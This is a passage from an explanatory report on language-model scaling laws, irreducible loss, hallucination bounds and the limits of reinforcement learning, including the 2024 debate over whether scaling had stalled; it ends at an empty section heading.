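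The 39% figure describes one collection of models and tests, so it is not a general success rate. Average performance over many tasks can also be easier to predict than performance on a single task. Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may eventually make such forecasts reliable, but they advise checking the trend separately for each task and setup.

A good fit between loss and task scores can also suggest a limit on performance that doesn't exist. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT* used a straight line to relate loss to scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Working backwards from GPT-4's score of 86.4%, it estimated a loss of about 1.85 per word, close to an earlier prediction of 1.87. Because the estimate assumes the line is correct, this agreement is only weak evidence for the line.

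Extending any such line to the irreducible loss gives a maximum score. For example, a line might pass through 70% at a loss of 2 nats and rise 5 points for every 0.1 nats that the loss falls. The maximum would then be 85.5% with the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 and 79% with the refitted floor of 1.82. Neither number is a limit on scores, because the line need not stay straight.

### Probability on the wrong options

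*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces an additional problem with multiple-choice tests by following the calculation of a score step by step. The calculation begins with the probability of the correct option among everything the model could write. Dividing this by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest.

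The study used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the measure was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

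The difficulty is that a model can improve on the correct option and improve even more on a wrong one. Here is a made-up question with four options:

| Model | Correct option | Main wrong option | Each of the other two | Share of the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 53% | Right |
| Larger | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 33% | Wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option than the smaller one (1.61 nats compared with 2.30), but it gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, and wrong if all of it is on one.

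Averaging over many questions does not cancel these effects, because moving probability between two wrong options may or may not change the result. In the team's data, correct and wrong options usually gained probability together as compute grew. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. A reliable forecast might need a separate curve for each wrong option on each question, and nobody has shown this is feasible. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast avoided the problem because programming problems have no list of wrong options.

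### When the less accurate model has the lower loss

Loss also depends on a model's confidence, which can outweigh how often it is right. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each one always gives its preferred answer the same probability:

| Accuracy | Probability of the preferred answer | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 93% | 0.999 | 0.48 |

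The model with 90% accuracy has a higher loss than the one with 80%, because its loss on each mistake is 6.91 nats. Its overall loss is about the same as that of a model that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5. At the same level of confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 92.8% to match the loss of the model with 80% accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives this break-even accuracy for any two levels of confidence.

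A transformer copying a string of zeros and ones can provably make a definite mistake that barely raises its average loss. With most of the usual ways of encoding position, changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly changes the transformer's output probabilities. So a model that confidently copies a very long string of zeros will also write only zeros when one of the symbols is a one.

Suppose this happens with a string of 10,000 symbols, and the model gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the single one a probability of 0.001. The copy is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.0017 nats, compared with 0.0010 for the correct copy of the zeros. As the strings get longer, the two losses converge. The training signal from the mistake also shrinks towards zero, so training does less and less to correct it.

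The proof shows that such inputs exist for any transformer of this kind that copies some endless string confidently, but not that they are common in ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer trained on copying and, less cleanly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

To see how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one, they trained a small transformer to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones and saved a version every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. This is a single artificial task, but it suggests that perplexity is a much safer way to compare models on text that resembles their training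 data than on text that doesn't.

### Whether the floor makes mistakes unavoidable

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that some tasks have a limit on reliability that no amount of scaling can remove. It defines this limit, the reliability ceiling, as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y).

X is the prompt and Y is the desired output. H(Y) is the entropy of the output when the prompt is unknown, H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the prompt is known, and I(X;Y) is the difference between the two. A model given only the prompt cannot provide more information about Y than the prompt contains, so no model can exceed R*.

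The theorem is sound, but R* is the share of uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes, which can be very different from the share of correct answers. Suppose yes and no are equally common overall, and each prompt makes one of them 70% likely. Then H(Y) is 0.69 nats, H(Y|X) is 0.61 and R* is 12%, but a model that always picks the likelier answer matches Y 70% of the time. If the other 30% are mistakes by the people who wrote the answers, the model is right every time.

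The paper also offers evidence from benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have nearly equal scores, those scores are near-perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models also score close together, but well below the maximum. This pattern fits the idea of a ceiling set by the task, but it does not show where any ceiling lies, because models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses and graders of writing may rarely give full marks.

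Whether uncertainty leads to mistakes depends on what is uncertain:

| What is uncertain | Example | Effect of more context | Effect of permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Which of several good names to give a variable | Lowers the loss, but any of the names would work | None needed |
| A fact missing from the prompt | When a user's train leaves | Removes the uncertainty if it includes the fact | Prevents a false answer without supplying the true one |
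| An answer that the prompt determines | The prime factors of a number | Not needed in principle, though hints or a calculator may help | Prevents a wrong answer without solving the problem |

Uncertainty about wording adds to the loss on almost any text, but it doesn't have to cause errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that many programs can meet the same specification. The entropy of the code is therefore positive, but R* is 1 if every working program counts as correct. The paper also describes a permanent "subjective gap" in tasks such as creative writing, where the right output depends on taste. More context cannot close that gap, but a story that differs from what a reader had in mind is not a mistake in the way a false date is.

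When a fact is missing from the prompt, more context can remove the uncertainty completely. Suppose a user's train leaves at one of four equally likely times. The best possible guess is right 25% of the time, and R* is zero. With the user's ticket in the prompt, R* is 1. Search tools and added documents work this way. A model can also learn a fact during training, such as the capital of France, and then not need it in the prompt.

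### Rare facts and hallucination

Training works less well for facts that people rarely write about. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. The bound applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. It holds even in an idealised setting where the training text contains no false statements.

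*Innovation* (2026) explains that, under the theorem's assumptions, the hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the probability that the next fact to come up was not in the training text. The approximation gets worse as the training text grows relative to the number of statements missing from it.

One can estimate the missing mass by counting the facts that appear exactly once. For example, if a text mentions birthdays 10,000 times and 2,000 of those mentions are for people whose birthday appears only once, the missing mass is about 20%. A calibrated model that always names a date would then be wrong at least roughly 20% of the time.

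In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts these one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not produce unavoidable errors in pretraining.

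Most of these errors come from limited data and have little to do with the irreducible loss. A predictor that had learned everyone's birthday would have no loss on birthdays, so the loss from missing birthdays belongs mainly in the data penalty of the Chinchilla formula. More text reduces this loss if it contains the missing facts. If nobody has written a birthday down, the model has to get the date from the user or say that it doesn't have it.

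Pretraining discourages a model from outputting "I don't know". Suppose the training text contains a person's birthday and the model has no information about it. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is 5.90 nats. If it instead gives 99% to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats, even though it would almost never output a false date.

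Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and evaluation also reward guessing. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess might earn a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right.

OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. It also states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. This is compatible with the 2023 theorem, because a model that abstains no longer has to match the probabilities of its training text.

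### Questions with one right answer

When the prompt determines the answer, the entropy of the answer is zero, so the irreducible loss cannot cause a mistake. A model may still fail because it lacks the skill or the computing power, for example when factoring a large number.

Longer answers have more chances to go wrong, even when each step is easy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that if each new token has at least a probability ε of spoiling an output that was acceptable so far, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.001 and L at 1,000, this bound is about 37%, the same figure as in the comparison with chip-making.

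The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. A model that runs its own program, finds the bug and fixes it violates that assumption. The paper shows that a checker that corrects errors during generation can slow the decline. According to the paper, this should work well for code, where many errors are visible in a few neighbouring lines, and poorly for poetry, where the quality of a line can depend on lines not yet written.

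## Reinforcement learning and its own fitted ceilings

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a test, whether or not people would have written them. The entropy of human text therefore doesn't limit the reward, and a model can get better at tasks while its loss on ordinary text rises. Scores in reinforcement learning also often level off with scale, at a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve. But in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) raised one such ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved just by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer.

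### What reward does to loss

When developers use reinforcement learning for mathematics or code, the model usually attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, which raises the average of

Σ q(y|x) r(x, y),

where q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x, y) is the reward. The probabilities of human text, which determine the loss, do not appear.

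Take the earlier example of a question that writers answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise all get wrong in the same way:

| Model's probability of the right answer | Average reward | Loss on the writers' answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.07 |

Pretraining pushes the model towards the top row, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards the bottom row.

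In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this with training text whose probabilities they knew exactly. They trained small models on 9 million written games about opening a chest. The key works 80% of the time, unless the lock has changed, and then only a hammer works. The player in these games switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the correct probability that the lock had changed. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, that is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models gave 22% and 56%, so their loss at these decisions was almost exactly the entropy.

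The policy that wins most often is to try the key again after one failure and switch after two. Reinforcement learning moved the models toward this policy, so that they switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% of the time after two. Across the experiment, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the models' reward and the best possible reward. Going by these averages, the models' excess loss on the original games rose from almost zero to about 0.05 nats after one failure and 0.10 nats after two.

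Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in larger models in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Llama 2 and OLMo models trained on human preferences had a higher loss than their base models on nine collections of text, including chat data, and they still did worse after further training on each collection. Preference training rewards answers that people like, so this is only indirect evidence about training on checkable answers. For checkable answers, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that solutions written by the base model, including correct ones, became less likely during training.

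Pretraining loss still helps predict how well reinforcement learning will work. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This result doesn't depend on the irreducible loss E, since subtracting E from every loss would leave the ranking unchanged.

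### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted the average pass rate R with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis, and B sets how steeply it rises. With B at 1.7, the fitted value for the paper's longest run, a model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

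The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half, excluding the first 1,500 hours, closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 0.645. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but each covers only a two- to threefold increase in compute within a single run. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered at least a ten-thousandfold increase and predicted the loss of a new model from smaller ones.

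The fitted ceiling also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues tried the power law A − D/C^B on the same run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

In other studies, the S-shaped curve has been less clearly the right choice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended two runs to almost twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Shen and colleagues used a straight line for most of their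 chess models because the runs were too short to locate a ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the S-shaped curve to theorem proving, but uses the fitted ceiling only to supplement long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

### Which changes moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare training methods. A method can look better in a short run because it is faster, yet level off lower. Here are some of the changes they tested:

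| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| A newer training objective (CISPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher | Faster |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer, up from 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems per training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating answers continuously while training updates the model | About the same | Much faster |
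| Different ways of rescaling rewards | About the same | About the same |

Arithmetic matters because separate programs generate the answers and train the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates.

The team combined its best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they approached them. Going back to the older objective, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. More precise arithmetic also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped the larger one. A change that raises one recipe's ceiling may therefore not raise another's. Three repeats of the full recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02 for A, so smaller differences mean little.

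### Comparing A with E

At high compute, the S-shaped curve is approximately A − D/C^B. This has the same form as the pretraining formula E + K/C^γ, except that it rises toward a ceiling A instead of falling toward a floor E. Both A and E depend on the training recipe. In the limited-data experiments, combining several models lowered the fitted floor, much as Khatri and colleagues raised a fitted ceiling by changing the numerical precision.

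E differs from A because it might equal the entropy of the text, which exists independently of the training recipe, so any model that reaches a loss below a fitted floor shows that the floor is too high. No property of the mathematics problems corresponds to A. Each problem has a checkable answer, and a perfect solver would get them all right if the answer key is correct. The roughly 35% of problems that the 8-billion-parameter model would still fail at its ceiling reflect the limits of that model and recipe. The larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

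### Scores attainable from a pretraining budget

A ceiling fitted to one model does not show what scores a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated those scores in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing results for publicly available models and more than 2,000 new ones. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the compute used to pretrain the base model to the score that only about 2% of post-trained models exceed.

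These are the estimates for 10^24 FLOP, about 1.7 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla:

| Test | Attainable score | Did the estimate hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less well at first |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | No, scores kept rising |
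| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

The researchers tested whether the curves held over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models released in the next, up to March 2025. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of newer models were above the curve.

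Base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little there, but they scored far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. The curves therefore describe what developers had achieved with the post-training of the time, and a better method could raise them without more pretraining. The curves also do not use the loss or its floor.

### New abilities or old ones

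Silver and Sutton recommend reinforcement learning as a way past the limits of imitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning as currently practised mostly makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already produce.

Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This can favour a model that is usually wrong, as in this made-up comparison:

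| Model | Success rate per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% on every problem | 5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50% on four-fifths of problems, 0% on the rest | 40% | 80% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems. They also checked two competition problems and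 found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's answers.

By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment could change it.

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is not practical to find by sampling, so training that makes it common adds something useful, even if the base model already gave it a positive probability.

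Later experiments found both gains and losses when models were allowed many attempts. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, training a Qwen model on mathematics lowered the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts on the AIME 2024 competition, but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the base model rarely succeeded. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved results on school mathematics problems for both 1 and 32 attempts. When the checkpoint had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning worsened the result for 32 attempts.

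Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods used to reach the answers. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per problem, compared with 3.24 for the base model, yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a method was new. In chess, where Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every move, training on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. Training on hard puzzles raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also raised the probability of wrong ones.

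Reinforcement learning can redirect a whole solution by changing a few choices to ones the base model would seldom make, while the base model can write most of the solution itself. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training does more than sharpen the base model, making likely answers likelier as a low temperature does. It used a 4-billion-parameter model whose success rate on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. Sharpening the base model gave no consistent gain on AIME. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised it to 13.2%.

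The chest experiment suggests when training will find a rare solution. Reinforcement learning compares attempts in groups, and the model learns to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins. With about 10 such groups over a run, the model had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch. The chance was even with 35 groups and nine in ten with 80. Suppose a run makes 100,000 attempts in small groups, and one attempt in 10,000 uses the right action and wins. That gives about 10 successful groups, so the model probably won't learn the action, but with eight times as many attempts it probably will.

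When the right switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times the budget. An ability that reinforcement learning appears unable to add may therefore just need more attempts. Models that learned the switch also generalized it widely. One learned to switch tools on an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative during training.

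On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly builds on things the base model already does occasionally, and it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts. This does not imply a fixed ceiling, because more attempts can turn up rarer behaviors to build on, and habits learned on some problems can carry over to others. These studies mostly used small models and short runs, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

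### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for nearly 80 years (OpenAI, 2026). In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. If he was right, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 must shrink to zero as n grows.

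The model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce many more unit distances. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof.

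OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. Developers generally make reasoning models by pretraining them on text, most of it written by people, and then using reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that such a system can go beyond what people had achieved on a problem, even though the argument for an imitation ceiling might seem to rule this out. Theorems about perfect imitation don't apply to a model that has also been trained on reward.

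Number theorists already knew the mathematical tools well, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, although their use on this problem appears to be new. The model could have learned the tools from human text. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper, says AI systems can work longer on difficult approaches "without getting overwhelmed."

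The proof does not show how much pretraining contributed. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to keep a long argument consistent, and the compute it used while working on the problem may also have helped. OpenAI's announcement gives success rates for different amounts of that compute, but no comparison with the base model. One could let the base model attempt the same problem with the same total compute and check its output, but failure could again mean only that it needed more attempts.

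## The 2024 reports that scaling had stopped working

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of one another that new models at leading AI companies had fallen short of expectations. Many people concluded that the scaling laws had stopped working, but the reports included no loss figures, so outsiders could not tell whether any model's loss differed from what the scaling laws predicted. Those laws also predict that each new generation will lower the loss by less than the one before.

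### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

OpenAI's disappointing model was known internally as Orion. The Information first reported that the models behind products such as ChatGPT appeared to be improving more slowly. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but not consistently better at programming.

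Bloomberg's article, which NDTV republished, reported disappointing results at three companies. OpenAI's Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, partly because the company had too little code to train on. A new version of Gemini fell short of Google's internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor on evaluations, but not by as much as its size and cost seemed to warrant.

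Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). At a research conference in December, he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computing power was growing but the data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

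Other leaders disagreed. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" in reply to Gary Marcus, a critic who had predicted diminishing returns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more cautiously called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that would probably continue. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that one speaker at the conference thought training on huge amounts of internet data had hit a wall but AI progress had not.

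People on both sides had something to gain. Booth points out that Sutskever's new company had far less computing power than its rivals, while Anthropic's business depended on producing more powerful models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor found very little new information behind the change of mood. They accepted that companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but noted that technical problems, such as a training run that failed to converge or broke down across several data centres, could also explain this.

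### What "scaling breaks down" can mean

People used phrases like this for at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The loss leaves the fitted curve | Losses for the new model and smaller ones, trained in the same way and measured on the same held-out text |
| The loss stays on the curve, but performance on tasks stops improving | Losses and task scores for the same series of models, with comparable post-training |
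| Tasks improve, but too slowly to pay | The cost of the model, the value of the improvement, and what the same money could have achieved elsewhere |

The November reports were about tasks and costs, namely that Orion was weak at programming and that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved too little for its price. Anthropic's reply was about the scaling curve, so both the reports and the reply could have been right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to this view in a December comment quoted by Willison (2024). He agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks, but argued that scaling was continuing through the compute that models use after training.

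Even with loss figures, it can be hard to tell whether a scaling curve has failed, because a wrong estimate of the irreducible loss looks much like a breakdown. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 1.79 nats and the refitted constants predict 1.88. A developer who trusted the original constants and measured 1.88 might conclude that scaling had stopped working, when only the fitted irreducible loss and exponents were wrong.

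Wang notes that a temporary shortage of data, a problem with the optimiser and a permanent limit can look alike over a short range. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the problem was temporary. If several well-chosen designs level off at the same loss over a long range, a permanent limit becomes more plausible.

A model can also depart from the scaling curve because its training text changed, and this does not refute the law. A curve fitted to human-written text does not predict the loss of a model trained on text generated by other models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports OpenAI's finding that pretraining Orion on synthetic data made it too similar to earlier models.

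Sutskever's point about data is different because the Chinchilla formula already implies it. If the supply of text stops at 15 trillion tokens and a model reads each one once, the data penalty is about 0.07 nats under the original constants and 0.03 under the refit, however large the model. Even if the formula were exactly right, pretraining would then stop improving models as it had before, because developers would have no more new human text to add.

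Whether further scaling is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an extreme example from poker, in which giving a program 20 seconds of computation per hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. A company with that option might stop enlarging its models even if their losses still followed the scaling curve exactly.

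### Slow gains are what the law predicts

With the best division of compute, the Chinchilla formula makes the number of parameters grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. Substituting these into A/N^α and B/D^β shows that both penalties shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the original exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, reducible loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.154. Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. With the refitted exponents, it takes about 50 times as much.

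Successive GPT models were roughly this far apart in compute. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses estimates of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which means each model used about 70 times as much as the last. The next table applies the original Chinchilla constants to these amounts and to two more steps of the same size. The models' real losses differ from those in the table because OpenAI used different text and divided compute differently.

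| Compute (FLOP) | Model with about this much | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Improvement on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 | GPT-2 | 0.49 | 2.18 | |
| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.24 |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 0.13 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 | | 0.07 | 1.76 | 0.06 |
| 10^29 | | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.03 |

Every row is exactly on the curve, yet each improvement is about half the previous one. If people at OpenAI expected another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, they may have expected more than the law predicted.

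They may also have been comparing steps of different sizes. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute might need a million GPUs, more than any cluster had at the time. For a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute, the formula predicts an improvement of 0.04 nats, a third of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had not published Orion's compute, so outsiders could not tell how large an improvement to expect. Sevilla also got the impression from talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic that they had hoped for a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

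### Small gains in loss, large gains in task length

A small improvement in loss can still be worth a lot. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task a model can finish if it gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 90% accurate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. In percentage points, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is a tenth of the improvement from 90% to 99%, but each lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer.

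In a test of the effect of model size, models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. Each turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan. Almost all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains from size did not seem to be shrinking, although the test included at most four sizes from each model family.

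However, the errors were not independent. Models, including larger ones, became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it. Training models to reason can therefore lengthen the tasks they can complete in ways that a pretraining curve does not describe.

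Under the formula for task length, if the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of a task would take about 90 times as much compute. Ord cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third, which together multiply effective compute by 12 each year. At that rate, task length would double about every 22 months. The evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of seven months on software tasks, so either errors per step fall faster than the reducible loss or improvements outside pretraining account for much of the progress.

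Financial returns may not track either the loss or the length of tasks a model can complete. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a food-delivery app that works 80% of the time. Few people would rely on it, so the last 20 percentage points could be worth more than the first 80. But Narayanan and colleagues also expect companies to take a decade or more to build products that make full use of existing abilities. Revenue could therefore grow faster or slower than ability, and we can't tell which from a loss curve.

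### The sceptics' case

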